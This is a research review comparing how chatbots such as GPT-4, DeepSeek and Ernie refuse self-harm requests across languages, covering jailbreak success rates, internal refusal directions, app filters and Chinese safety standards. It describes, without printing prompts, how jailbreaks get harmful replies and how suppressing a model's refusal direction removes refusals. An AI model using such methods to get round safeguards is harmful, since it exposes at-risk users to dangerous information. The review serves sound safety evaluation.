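*Differences in Safety Risks Across Languages in Health-Relevant Queries* (Joshi, 2026), published in a medical informatics journal, is the only one of these tests to report self-harm rates by language. It tested GPT-4 as it was in April 2024, with 167 questions on self-harm, 733 on violence and 100 on drugs. The questions were in English, Spanish and Hindi, with the Hindi written in the Latin alphabet.

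Direct requests succeeded less than 5% of the time in every language. Joshi then applied two jailbreak tactics to each question, and people graded the replies. These are the results for self-harm:

| Language | Harmful replies, tactic A | Harmful replies, tactic B | Refusals, both tactics | Unclear, irrelevant or empty, both tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65.9% | 62.9% | 28.4% | 7.2% |
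| Spanish | 62.9% | 47.3% | 23.1% | 21.9% |
| Hindi | 72.5% | 85.0% | 12.3% | 9.0% |

Hindi was the weakest language with both tactics, as expected from the 2023 pattern. English was weaker than Spanish. Across both tactics, 64.4% of replies in English were harmful, compared with 55.1% in Spanish, a language gap of about 9 points. On its face, this resembles Colville's case, in which a jailbreak for self-harm information worked better in English than in another high-resource language.

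GPT-4 refused less often in Spanish (23.1% of attempts) than in English (28.4%). Spanish still had fewer harmful replies because it had far more that the graders could not classify, some of which may have contained partial information. If every ambiguous reply counted as harmful, the rate would be higher in Spanish (76.9%) than in English (69.5%), so the direction of the gap depends on how graders treat unclear replies. Colville faced the same kind of decision when he judged which replies were detailed enough to count.

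A rough comparison of Joshi's figures shows a similar pattern across languages for self-harm, violence and drugs. With the two tactics combined, English was 14 points safer than Hindi on self-harm, 17 points safer on violence and 16.5 points safer on drugs. It was 9 points less safe than Spanish on self-harm and 6 points less safe on both violence and drugs. This similarity supports the Stanford team's view that safety is largely one trait.

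This may not hold for a jailbreak like Colville's. Both of Joshi's tactics disguise the text of a question, so GPT-4 may not have detected the subject soon enough to treat self-harm differently from other topics. Colville's conversations had openly turned to self-harm, and his chatbots had already offered hotlines. Training specific to self-harm was therefore much more likely to affect the reply, and that training may be stronger in one language than in another.

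## What happens inside the model when the language changes

All the tests so far measured replies, so they can show that a model refuses less often in one language, but not why. To refuse a dangerous request, a model must recognize it as dangerous, and that recognition must then lead to a refusal. If either step fails, the user gets an answer, so the reply alone doesn't show which step failed.

The warnings in DeepSeek's and Ernie's English replies to Colville suggest that the second step failed. This is weak evidence, because a model can also learn in training to add warnings to a subject automatically. Researchers get better evidence by examining the calculations inside a model.

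### Danger as a pattern of numbers

A language model turns text into numbers. For each word or part of a word, every stage of the model's calculation produces a list of several thousand numbers, and the model uses these lists to work out what to write next. Researchers call such a list an internal representation. A single number in it rarely means anything on its own, but a property of the text, such as its language or how dangerous a request is, can appear as a consistent pattern across many of the numbers. Researchers call this pattern a direction. They can find one by comparing averages:

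direction = average list for harmful requests − average list for harmless requests.

Suppose each request's list had only two numbers, averaging (5, 3) for harmful requests and (1, 3) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so only the first number separates the two groups. A new request with the list (4.5, 7) would look harmful because its first number is close to 5. Real directions involve thousands of numbers, but the principle is the same, and every request gets a score for how strongly the direction appears in it.

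Recognizing a harmful request and refusing it have different patterns inside the model. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined three small open models, two versions of Meta's Llama and one of Alibaba's Qwen. At the end of the user's request, the models' lists of numbers grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, but just before the reply began, they grouped mainly by whether the model was going to refuse. When a model went on to answer a harmful request, its list still resembled those for other harmful requests at the earlier point, but resembled those for accepted requests at the later point.

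Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal pattern but left the danger pattern largely intact. A model in that state could plausibly produce mixed replies like those Colville saw.

Zhao and colleagues also found that the danger pattern varied much more between kinds of harm than the refusal pattern did. If other models work the same way, a language gap in the refusal step should affect most subjects, while a gap in recognition could affect only self-harm.

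### A refusal pattern that languages share

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (May 2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues compared refusal patterns in 14 languages, including English and Chinese. They machine-translated English requests into the other 13 languages and tested models from four families: Meta's Llama 3, Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and 01.AI's Yi.

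The patterns were roughly parallel, meaning that much the same numbers rose and fell together whichever language the request was in. To test whether this similarity mattered for behaviour, the team interfered with the pattern found in Chinese, German or Thai. Refusals then fell sharply in all the languages where the model normally refused. English and Chinese refusals in these models seem to depend on largely the same mechanism, so a model is less likely to have a strong safeguard in Chinese and an entirely separate, weak one in English.

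However, a shared mechanism did not produce equal safety. The results for three models follow, with a separation score from −1 to 1 that measures how clearly harmful and harmless requests form two groups in the model's numbers. A higher score means clearer separation.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered, English | 1.9% | 9.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests answered, Chinese | 11.9% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
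| Harmful requests answered, Yoruba | 82.9% | 74.0% | 56.6% |
| Separation, English | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Separation, Chinese | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Separation, Yoruba | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

All three models were weaker in Chinese than in English, even the one from Alibaba, so none of them showed the pattern Colville reported.

To explain the failures outside English, Wang and colleagues argue that the refusal pattern exists in the other languages, but harmful and harmless requests lie closer together there, which weakens the signal to refuse. The table supports this for Chinese, which has a lower separation score than English in every model. The explanation fits Yoruba, a West African language, much less well. In Llama and Qwen, Yoruba has a higher separation score than Chinese, yet those models answered five to seven times as many harmful requests in Yoruba as in Chinese. The team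 replies that the harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the score even though the group is not far from the harmless one.

### Recognized but not refused

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue that this account is incomplete. They tested the same three models in 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, including English and Chinese, but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones.

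They then used one danger pattern from the ten high-resource languages to score requests in all the others. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and even the worst results were far above that. The models' internal numbers therefore still differed between harmful and harmless requests in languages where the models often failed to refuse.

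The level of the scores had changed. In the two-number example, suppose a model refuses when the first number is above 3. If harmful requests in some language average 2.8 and harmless ones 0.5, the two groups are easy to tell apart, but many harmful requests score just below 3, so the model doesn't refuse them. Aziz and colleagues found a shift of this kind in all three models. They don't claim it explains every failure, because some requests were hard to separate and some failures remained after they corrected for the shift. The mix of causes also differed between models.

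The two teams may disagree less than it seems, because the separation score compares whole lists of numbers, while the later test measures only one pattern within them. Harmful and harmless requests can produce similar lists overall and still differ reliably in that pattern.

The shared pattern has limits. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the May 2025 work on a larger Qwen2.5 model with three more languages. The model answered 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. The refusal patterns she derived from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect in any language, including their own. English and Chinese are much more common in training data, so this limit probably matters little for Colville's comparison.

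The idea of a shifted level matters more. A jailbreak that gives a request a new purpose might lower the request's score a little in both languages. If DeepSeek's score for that request started slightly lower in English, the jailbreak could take it below the point of refusal in English but not in Chinese. A small difference inside the model would then determine whether it refused or answered. Nobody has measured whether this happened.

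### Distress can be harder to recognize in Chinese

In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) gave GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B the same material in English and Chinese and asked each model to classify it. They found evidence against taking a firm refusal in Chinese as a sign that the model recognizes distress better in that language.

In one task, the models read conversations about a fictional person with mental health difficulties and decided whether each was stigmatizing. In another, they read social media posts and rated the writer's depression as minimal, mild, moderate or severe. In the table below, recall is the share of stigmatizing conversations that a model flagged, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct.

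| | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | Qwen3, English | Qwen3, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of stigmatizing content | 0.466 | 0.428 | 0.547 | 0.441 |
| Precision | 0.943 | 0.927 | 0.930 | 0.927 |
| Depression underestimated | 18.5% | 21.7% | 12.4% | 15.4% |
| Depression overestimated | 36.9% | 35.0% | 42.9% | 42.9% |

GPT-4o and Qwen3 both missed more stigmatizing content in Chinese than in English, while their precision hardly changed. They also underestimated depression more often in Chinese. GPT-4o underestimated 43 posts only in Chinese and 11 only in English, and Qwen3 underestimated 46 and 17. Their ratings shifted downward most for moderate and severe cases. This is worrying because the study's definition of severe depression includes clear suicidal thoughts or plans.

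The differences are modest, though, and both models still overestimated severity more often than they underestimated it. When Xu and Hu repeated the tests with fewer runs and another machine translation, the extra underestimates in Chinese remained clear for Qwen3 (33 posts against 10) but not for GPT-4o, where the difference (24 against 15) could easily be due to chance.

All the Chinese material was translated from English. People writing in Chinese may describe distress differently, for instance through physical symptoms, and a model might recognize their own words better or worse than a translation. Spotting stigma is a different skill from noticing that a user is at risk, so the depression results are more relevant to self-harm than the recall figures.

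The study did not test refusals, but it shows why a firmer refusal in Chinese does not necessarily mean better recognition of distress. A model might refuse in Chinese because the subject is sensitive, regardless of the user's condition. Changing the stated purpose would be unlikely to overcome such a refusal, because the refusal would not depend on the purpose. It would also turn away clinicians and worried parents. A tester could check for this by asking harmless questions about suicide in both languages and seeing whether the chatbot refuses more of them in Chinese.

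### Why a refusal might hold in Chinese and fail in English

At least four features of a model could produce Colville's result, and more than one may be involved.

DeepSeek and Baidu may have used mostly Chinese examples to teach their models what to refuse. In that case, models from Chinese companies should be safer in Chinese on most subjects, and models from other countries should not. DeepSeek's chat model fits, since it was weakest in English in the Stanford test. There is also some support in *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety test in four languages on which a score of 1 is perfectly safe. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.49 in English and 0.52 in all four languages combined. Each language had 670 prompts, so the average for the other three must be about

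(4 × 0.52 − 0.49) / 3 ≈ 0.53.

R1 has the same small advantage outside English. But by the same calculation, Alibaba's Qwen3 scores 0.67 in English and about 0.58 in the other languages, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 scores 0.62 in English and about 0.57 in the others. Having a Chinese developer is therefore not enough to make a model safer outside English, although the combined scores do not separate Chinese from the other languages.

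A model can be weakest in English even if its developer isn't Chinese. Every Grok configuration in the Stanford test was weakest in English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports that Llama was also most vulnerable in English, while two other open model families, Olmo and Apertus, failed more often after translation. Chinese safety examples are a poor explanation for the Grok and Llama results. The shared refusal pattern also weakens that explanation, because safety training in Chinese should strengthen refusals in English too, though perhaps not equally.

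Most of the evidence is against another possible explanation, that the models recognize danger better in Chinese. If they did, harmful and harmless requests should be easier to separate in Chinese, but separation was clearer in English in all three models that Wang and colleagues measured. Chinese prompts also led to more underestimates of depression. Failures in English should tend to come without a warning, but both of Colville's English failures included warnings.

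The narrower claim that one particular request seems more dangerous in Chinese is more plausible. Zhang and colleagues found that translation can change how threatening a question sounds, so the cause could simply be Colville's wording.

A model may also give fuller answers in its stronger language. If this explains the difference, the model would stop refusing about equally often in both languages, but its replies in the weaker one would be too vague or confused to count as harmful. *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a test in Indian languages, found that the average attack success rate rose from about 69% to 82% when models replied in English, and suggests that poorly written replies may account for some of the apparent safety in low-resource languages.

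This is harder to apply to Chinese, which DeepSeek and Ernie presumably write well. Colville describes the Chinese replies as refusals, although some may have been just vague. Huang and colleagues counted only concrete unsafe content as a success and still found R1 weaker in Chinese.

R1 may nevertheless write at greater length in English. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), R1 generally produced 500 to 700 tokens (words or parts of words) of visible reasoning when it answered questions about cultural values in English, but often none in Chinese. If visible reasoning is risky, as Ying and colleagues suggested, this difference could help explain why they found a large gap for R1 but not for V3. But those questions were not harmful, so R1 may behave differently when someone asks for dangerous information.

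Finally, each language may bring its own cultural associations from the model's training text. If these cause the gap, the gap should vary by subject and also appear in models from outside China, since they are trained on Chinese text too. In Chinese, R1 sometimes referred to Chinese policy even when the question did not mention China. Its answers to moral dilemmas also differed by language, giving more weight to social norms and collective harm in Chinese and to individual needs in English. A jailbreak that offers a personal reason for asking might therefore be more likely to work in English.

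Xu and Hu gave GPT-4o and Qwen3 questionnaires about mental illness stigma. The answers were more stigmatizing in Chinese than in English on nearly every scale. On a five-point scale measuring the shame attached to seeking psychological help, GPT-4o scored 2.33 in English and 2.86 in Chinese. Greater stigma might make a model quicker to end a conversation about suicide.

But the same attitude could also make a model take distress less seriously, so this explanation could account for almost any result. It also fits GPT-4o poorly, which Huang and colleagues found less safe in Chinese even though its answers there were more stigmatizing. If cultural attitudes to suicide were a major cause, the gaps between languages would probably stand out for self-harm. Joshi found similar gaps for self-harm, violence and drugs, but did not test Chinese.

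No study found so far has examined how DeepSeek or Ernie processes a self-harm request internally, in English or Chinese. The studies of R1's reasoning and values relied on the text it produced, and the studies of internal patterns used other models and general harmful requests.

Researchers could do this for DeepSeek, because the company lets people download and run its models. They could send the same self-harm requests in both languages, with and without a new stated purpose, and record the danger and refusal patterns each time. If the model were worse at recognizing danger in English, the danger score would be lower in English. If its safety training were too heavily Chinese, the danger scores might match while the refusal pattern was weaker in English. If the difference lay in how fully the model answered, both patterns could look the same in the two languages. To test for cultural associations,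 researchers would need to add other subjects and models from other countries. The results would not cover the filters in DeepSeek's app.

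## App filters, Chinese rules and developers' own tests

If DeepSeek's app had a better filter for Chinese than for English, it could refuse more reliably in Chinese even if its model were equally weak in both languages. Research on American chatbots shows that an app's own safeguards can change a large share of replies about suicide. It is much less clear that Chinese rules gave companies a reason to build better safeguards for Chinese.

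### What an app adds to its model

*Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared replies from the apps and APIs of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. It used 30 English questions related to suicide. In earlier work, 13 psychiatrists and psychologists had rated the risk of answering each one directly, from very low to very high. In March 2026, the team sent every question 100 times to each app and 100 times through each API, which produced 30,000 replies.

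Each question was asked in its own new conversation. The API requests had no system prompt. For the apps, a program typed the questions into the public websites, with memory features turned off where possible. GPT-4o mini then classified each reply as direct or not, where direct meant giving specific information or guidance on the question. It was not shown which chatbot had produced a reply or whether the reply came through the API or an app. Its classifications matched those of human graders on 96.3% of a sample of 300.

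A direct reply is not always a harmful one. Some of the questions ask for national statistics or how to help a friend, and a direct reply to those is usually what the user needs. The greatest concern is a group of 11 questions about lethality, on which direct replies fell from 47.7% through the API to 23.9% in the apps. Adding up the paper's results for these questions gives a share for each chatbot, out of 1,100 replies by each route:

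| Chatbot | Direct replies through the API | Direct replies in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.3% | 32.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 59.8% | 9.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.5% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.6% | 42.0% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.3) | 24.1% | 18.6% |
| All five | 47.7% | 23.9% |

Apps sometimes but not always add protection. Grok's app gave about 85% fewer direct replies than its API, Llama's 69% fewer and Claude's 52% fewer, but Gemini's app gave more. ChatGPT's app gave slightly fewer on the whole group of questions, but more on the six that clinicians had rated as very high risk, with 35 direct replies out of 600, compared with one through the API.

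Across all 30 questions, the team reports an odds ratio of 0.09 for a direct reply in the app compared with the API (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.10). If a question gets a direct reply 90% of the time through the API, the odds are 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. Multiplying by 0.09 gives odds of 0.81 in the app, or about a 45% chance of a direct reply.

This does not mean that the apps gave 91% fewer direct replies. The overall share fell only from 77.4% to 62.2%, and if we calculate an odds ratio from those two figures, it is about 0.48. The difference arises because the team's formula compares the two routes on the same question, while the overall shares mix easy questions with hard ones. An example with two questions shows the effect:

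| | API | App | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 90% | 45% | 0.09 |
| Question B | 10% | 1% | 0.09 |
| Average of the two | 50% | 23% | 0.30 |

The odds fall by the same factor on each question, but the effect looks much weaker in the average. The percentages are more useful than the odds ratio for judging how often users get a direct reply.

The confidence interval is also too narrow for predicting results on other questions. It is based on thousands of replies to only 30 questions, and the formula assumes that the app changes the odds of a direct reply by the same factor on every question. The results do not fit that assumption well. On one very-high-risk question, Claude replied directly in all 100 API attempts and none of the 100 app attempts. On three of the high-risk questions, it replied directly every time through both the API and the app.

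An app's replies may differ from the API's because of a filter, a system prompt, web search or a slightly different version of the model, and the study cannot show which. The API results may not always represent the bare model either. The team reached GPT-5.3 and Grok through a Microsoft cloud service. They checked Amazon's service for hidden filtering, but the paper's main text does not describe a similar check of Microsoft's. A filter there might help explain why ChatGPT looked so safe through the API. When Cantor and colleagues submitted the paper in April, they said they aimed to find out whether safe behaviour was "intrinsic to the model". In the published version, they ask only whether the replies differ by route, which the study's design can answer.

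In the study, 73.9% of direct replies to the high-risk and very-high-risk questions in the apps, and 64.4% through the API, also referred the user to help. Replies that both answer the question and refer the user to help are therefore common even without an app's extra safeguards, so the ones Colville got in English aren't evidence of a filter.

The apps' caution also made it harder to get direct advice. When the prompt simply asked for advice for a person with suicidal thoughts, whether the user or someone else, Grok replied directly in all 200 API attempts but in none of the 200 app attempts. The judge counted a reply that only referred the user to a crisis service as indirect, so the app may still have given a phone number.

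Cantor and colleagues did not test Chinese apps, Chinese prompts or jailbreaks. Their study shows how large an app's effect can be, but not whether DeepSeek's or Baidu's apps have such an effect, or in which language.

### How a filter could create a language gap

Suppose that a model gives a harmful reply to some share of requests and that the app's filter blocks some of those replies. The share that reaches users is

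harmful replies in the app = harmful replies from the model × (1 − share the filter blocks).

If the model fails 30% of the time in both languages, and the app's filter blocks 90% of those failures in Chinese but only 40% in English, users would see harmful replies 3% of the time in Chinese and 18% in English. A test through the API, which bypasses the app's filter, would show the same 30% failure rate in both languages.

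A filter can even reverse a gap. Huang and colleagues, who used the API, found that a combined jailbreak worked on DeepSeek-R1 84.8% of the time in Chinese and 69.1% in English. If an app had no filter for English, its Chinese filter would need to block only about 19% of the harmful replies to make the two languages equal, because

1 − 69.1 / 84.8 ≈ 0.19.

If a Chinese filter blocked 52%, matching the reduction in Claude's app, the Chinese rate would fall to about 41% and English would be weaker by 28 points. Colville's result is therefore compatible with the studies that found DeepSeek's model less safe in Chinese. But the comparison is rough, because the 52% comes from direct requests and a jailbreak may get past the filter as well as the model.

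A filter can work better in one language for reasons other than a classifier's training examples. A keyword list matches only the words on it, so a Chinese list won't catch a question in English unless somebody adds the English words. A company with mostly Chinese customers will also see more failures in Chinese and have more opportunities to fix them.

A filter would also explain why a jailbreak failed in Chinese. A keyword filter takes no account of the reason for a request, so it would block a forbidden term whether the user claimed to be a novelist or a nurse. But any such filter can't have blocked the whole subject, because all three apps discussed Colville's distress with him and gave him hotline numbers. To fit his account, a filter would have to block only more specific terms or check the model's reply for dangerous detail.

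The wording of a refusal could help show whether it came from a filter or the model. A filter that blocks a reply usually replaces it with a fixed message, whereas a model words its refusals differently each time. The China Media Project quotes only one reply at length, from DeepSeek. That reply responds closely to what the user wrote, so a model almost certainly wrote it. But it comes from the part of the conversation where Colville expressed distress, and he does not quote the Chinese refusals of the jailbreak.

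None of the tests of DeepSeek, Ernie or Doubao discussed so far compared the app with the API in both languages. A fairly small experiment could do this by sending perhaps 50 different requests in each language to both the app and the API, several times each. Subtracting the language gap in the API from the gap in the app would show how much the app's safeguards add.

### What the rules required in September 2025

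Colville suggested that the English versions were less regulated, which would be one reason a Chinese filter might be stronger. When he ran his test, the main Chinese rules on chatbots were the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that these measures cover any generative AI service offered to the public in mainland China, including those of foreign companies. The measures ban generative AI from "endangering the physical and mental health of others", as quoted by the China Media Project.

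The details are in a supporting technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003. It comes from TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity. A company that registers a chatbot with the authorities should assess it against this document and submit a report.

TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups:

| Group | Number of risks | Required on the keyword list | Required among questions to refuse |
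|---|---|---|---|
| A.1 Violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, terrorism, violence and pornography | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| A.2 Discrimination | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| A.3 Commercial violations | 5 | No | No |
| A.4 Violations of other people's rights, including danger to physical or mental health | 7 | No | No |
| A.5 Inaccurate or unreliable content in sensitive services such as psychological counselling | 2 | No | No |

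The document does not mention suicide or self-harm, which would most naturally fall under danger to health in A.4. The two requirements most likely to produce a refusal need to cover only A.1 and A.2, so they can leave out suicide and self-harm. The first is that a company's keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries. The second is that the company must write at least 500 questions that its model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of a random sample of at least 300 of these questions. It may refuse no more than 5% of a similar sample of questions that it should answer, some of which concern health.

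Self-harm could still appear in a separate, broader set of test questions, which must cover all 31 risks. This set should contain at least 2,000 questions, with at least 20 on each risk in A.4. A company draws at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the chatbot's replies must be free of all 31 risks. If a set of 2,000 included the recommended minimum of 20 questions on danger to health, about ten would appear in a sample of 1,000. The pass mark allows 100 failures in that sample, so a chatbot could fail every health question and still pass.

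Even those 20 questions might include none about suicide. Colville found none among the sample questions on health, which were overwhelmingly about preventing users from spreading health disinformation. He concluded that the government's priority in this clause was social stability, not the health of any individual. A cautious company is free to add hundreds of questions about self-harm, but the samples are a good indication of what a company would expect an official to check.

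TC260-003 also offers little protection against jailbreaks that change the stated purpose. It requires a chatbot to refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to elicit illegal or unhealthy information, and to answer all others normally. Such a jailbreak is meant to make a dangerous question look like one the chatbot should answer. A company must also monitor what users type, and take measures such as suspending the service if someone enters illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. Someone who kept retrying a jailbreak might lose access, but only if the company's system recognized the attempts.

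The document requires companies to employ enough monitoring staff for the size of the service. Their duties are to follow national policy, analyse complaints and improve the quality and safety of the content. The document does not require a person to step in when a user is at risk.

The standard mentions language only in its requirements on training data, under which a company must use several sources for each language, "such as Chinese, English, etc." The keyword list and test questions can be in a single language, so in September 2025 a company could have met the standard by testing its chatbot entirely in Chinese. This gives Colville's explanation some support, since English was less regulated in this respect. But the testing in Chinese did not have to include self-harm, so the rules alone cannot explain why the apps refused to give self-harm information in Chinese.

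TC260-003 covers services offered to the public within China, whatever language they use. It would apply to an English conversation in the Chinese app, but not to a separate English product for foreign users. It is unclear which product Colville used.

Regulation may still have had an indirect effect. A company that needs a list of 10,000 keywords also has to build a system to check text against it, and adding self-harm terms then takes little extra work. If the company includes only the minimum number of keywords for each risk, A.1 and A.2 account for 1,600 and 900 entries, and it can choose the other 7,500. Staff who worry about official criticism might well use some of those for suicide, and would probably start with Chinese terms.

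The rules on training data could have worked in a similar way. Companies must filter out illegal and unhealthy information, including content that endangers health, and must reject any source where such information makes up more than 5% of the content. If their filters worked better on Chinese text, the training data would have contained fewer dangerous details in Chinese. The effect on the model's replies is harder to predict, because a model can often use in one language what it has learned in another.

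There is no direct evidence for either effect. They also don't explain why Ernie and DeepSeek apparently performed worse in English than Doubao, which had to satisfy the same rules. If weak regulation of English were the whole cause, Doubao should have been just as exposed. Doubao may have had better safeguards for other reasons, or the tactic may have failed on it by chance.

### What has changed since

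*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard numbered GB/T 45654, replaced much of this detail on 1 November 2025, about two months after Colville's test. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it. It keeps the 31 risks, the 10,000 keywords and the pass marks. The keyword list and the questions to refuse still need to cover only A.1 and A.2.

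Test questions should now "fully cover each language supported by the service, such as Chinese and English". This applies to the broad set of 2,000 questions and to the sets that test refusals, but the standard names no language for the keyword list. The new wording is in an appendix marked "for reference", so it is probably closer to a recommendation than a strict duty. The English translation's editors, at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, question how far the authorities can enforce the standard's stricter parts while Chinese companies compete so hard.

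The pass marks also apply to the whole sample rather than to each language. If 5% of the questions were in English, a chatbot could fail them all and still score 95% on the broad test, which requires only 90%. A company could therefore follow the new wording without discovering, or at least having to fix, a serious weakness in English.

Baidu and DeepSeek are both listed among the drafters of the 2025 standard. The committee published it online at the end of June 2025, so both companies knew about the language requirement before Colville found their chatbots weaker in English. The standard was not yet in force, so this doesn't show that they ignored the requirement.

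The change of standard allows a rough test of whether regulation explains the gap. If weak English testing caused the gap, the gap should have narrowed after November 2025, at least on subjects the standard covers well. An unchanged gap would weaken the explanation somewhat. The test would need results from the same apps before and after that date, and Colville's few conversations are too small a baseline.

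China has also issued its first rules that deal explicitly with chatbots and suicide. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, issued them in April with four other government bodies, and they took effect on 15 July 2026. The rules apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, according to a law firm's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

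Article 8 bans these services from generating content that harms users' physical health, such as content that encourages, glorifies or hints at self-harm or suicide. A factual answer obtained through a jailbreak might do none of these, but it could still fall under the general wording about harm to health. Under Article 13, a company that notices extreme emotion in a user must promptly generate calming content that encourages the user to seek help. If a user is clearly in a life-threatening state, the company must intervene, for instance by providing assistance, and must contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Article 12 requires companies to collect those contact details in advance.

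This goes well beyond refusing to answer. It also requires a system that can recognize danger from a conversation, which Liu and colleagues found Doubao did unreliably in its English replies. The rules do not require a person to take over the conversation.

| | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654 (2025) | Rules on human-like services (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 entries | At least 10,000 entries | No list specified |
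| Test questions | At least 2,000, plus two sets of 500 on refusals | The same numbers, in every supported language | No numbers; companies must assess how they identify and respond to users in extreme states |
| Refusal rates | At least 95% of questions to refuse, at most 5% of questions to answer | The same | None |
| Suicide and self-harm | Covered only as a danger to health | Covered only as a danger to health | Named in Articles 8 and 13 |
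| Human involvement | Staff monitor quality and complaints | Staff monitor quality and complaints | Company must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Languages named | For training data only | For training data and test questions | None |

It is unclear whether the 2026 rules cover an ordinary conversation with DeepSeek or Doubao. When the rules were still a draft, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) pointed out that their effect would depend on whether they applied only to AI companions or to nearly all chatbots. The final text excludes customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research if they involve no continuing emotional interaction. A conversation in which a person starts by asking a general chatbot for facts and ends by confiding in it could be either covered or excluded.

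The companies seem to have read the rules fairly narrowly. According to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao announced that they would suspend their AI agent features around the time the rules took effect. They were apparently trying to withdraw the features most likely to be covered while keeping the main chatbot.

Overseas users probably get no protection. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, and Latham & Watkins think they are unlikely to cover providers based abroad. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* interprets the draft as excluding products for overseas users. If a company offers separate versions of its chatbot at home and abroad, the rules now require it to respond to suicide risk only in the domestic version. This could create a gap between English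 and Chinese in the future, although the law distinguishes between markets, not languages.

The fines are modest, at 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (roughly $15,000 to $30,000) when a violation endangers life or health and causes harm. In serious cases the authorities can also order a company to stop the service, which would cost a large company far more. The rules came into force ten months after Colville's test, so they cannot explain its result.

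### What developers' own tests can show

The companies could answer much of this themselves. They have the transcripts, know which safeguard produced each refusal, and can test in every language before releasing a product.

Chinese companies should already have some of the results. TC260-003 lets a company assess its own chatbot or hire an outside body. People in three positions of responsibility, including the company's legal representative, must sign a self-assessment. The report goes to the authorities, and TC260-003 doesn't require the company to publish it. Since November 2025, the tests for the report should include both English and Chinese if the chatbot supports them. A company would then need only to count the failures in each language separately.

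These figures would still be self-reported. The company writes the questions and may grade the replies, so it can pass by choosing easy questions without breaking any explicit rule. Training can also inflate the results. The 2025 standard suggests that companies build a bank of questions that make their model fail, use it to improve the model and then test again. This is a sensible way to repair known faults, but if the final assessment uses the same questions or close copies, a high refusal rate may show only that the model has learned those questions. Something similar may have happened with Schoene and Canca's scripts.

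American companies differ in how much they disclose about their models' safeguards. According to Cantor and colleagues, Anthropic publishes the system prompts it uses in Claude's app and says the API has no default one. xAI publishes Grok's system prompt, while OpenAI and Meta have not disclosed the ones in their apps. Outsiders can measure a published system prompt's effect in each language by running the model through the API with and without it, but they cannot test an unpublished filter this way.

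A refusal rate can be hard to interpret even when a company reports it candidly. Anthropic describes its approach to suicide and self-harm as "multi-layered", and a single refusal rate for such a system reflects both the model and everything around it, such as classifiers. If the rate were 99% in English and 97% in Chinese, the gap could come from the model, a classifier or both. Two companies with the same rates could also have different weaknesses.

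The most useful disclosure for Colville's question would be a table of harmful replies to self-harm requests in each language, through both the API and the app, with direct requests and jailbreaks counted separately. The table would also need to include the number of different questions, the number of replies, and the refusal rate for harmless questions about suicide.
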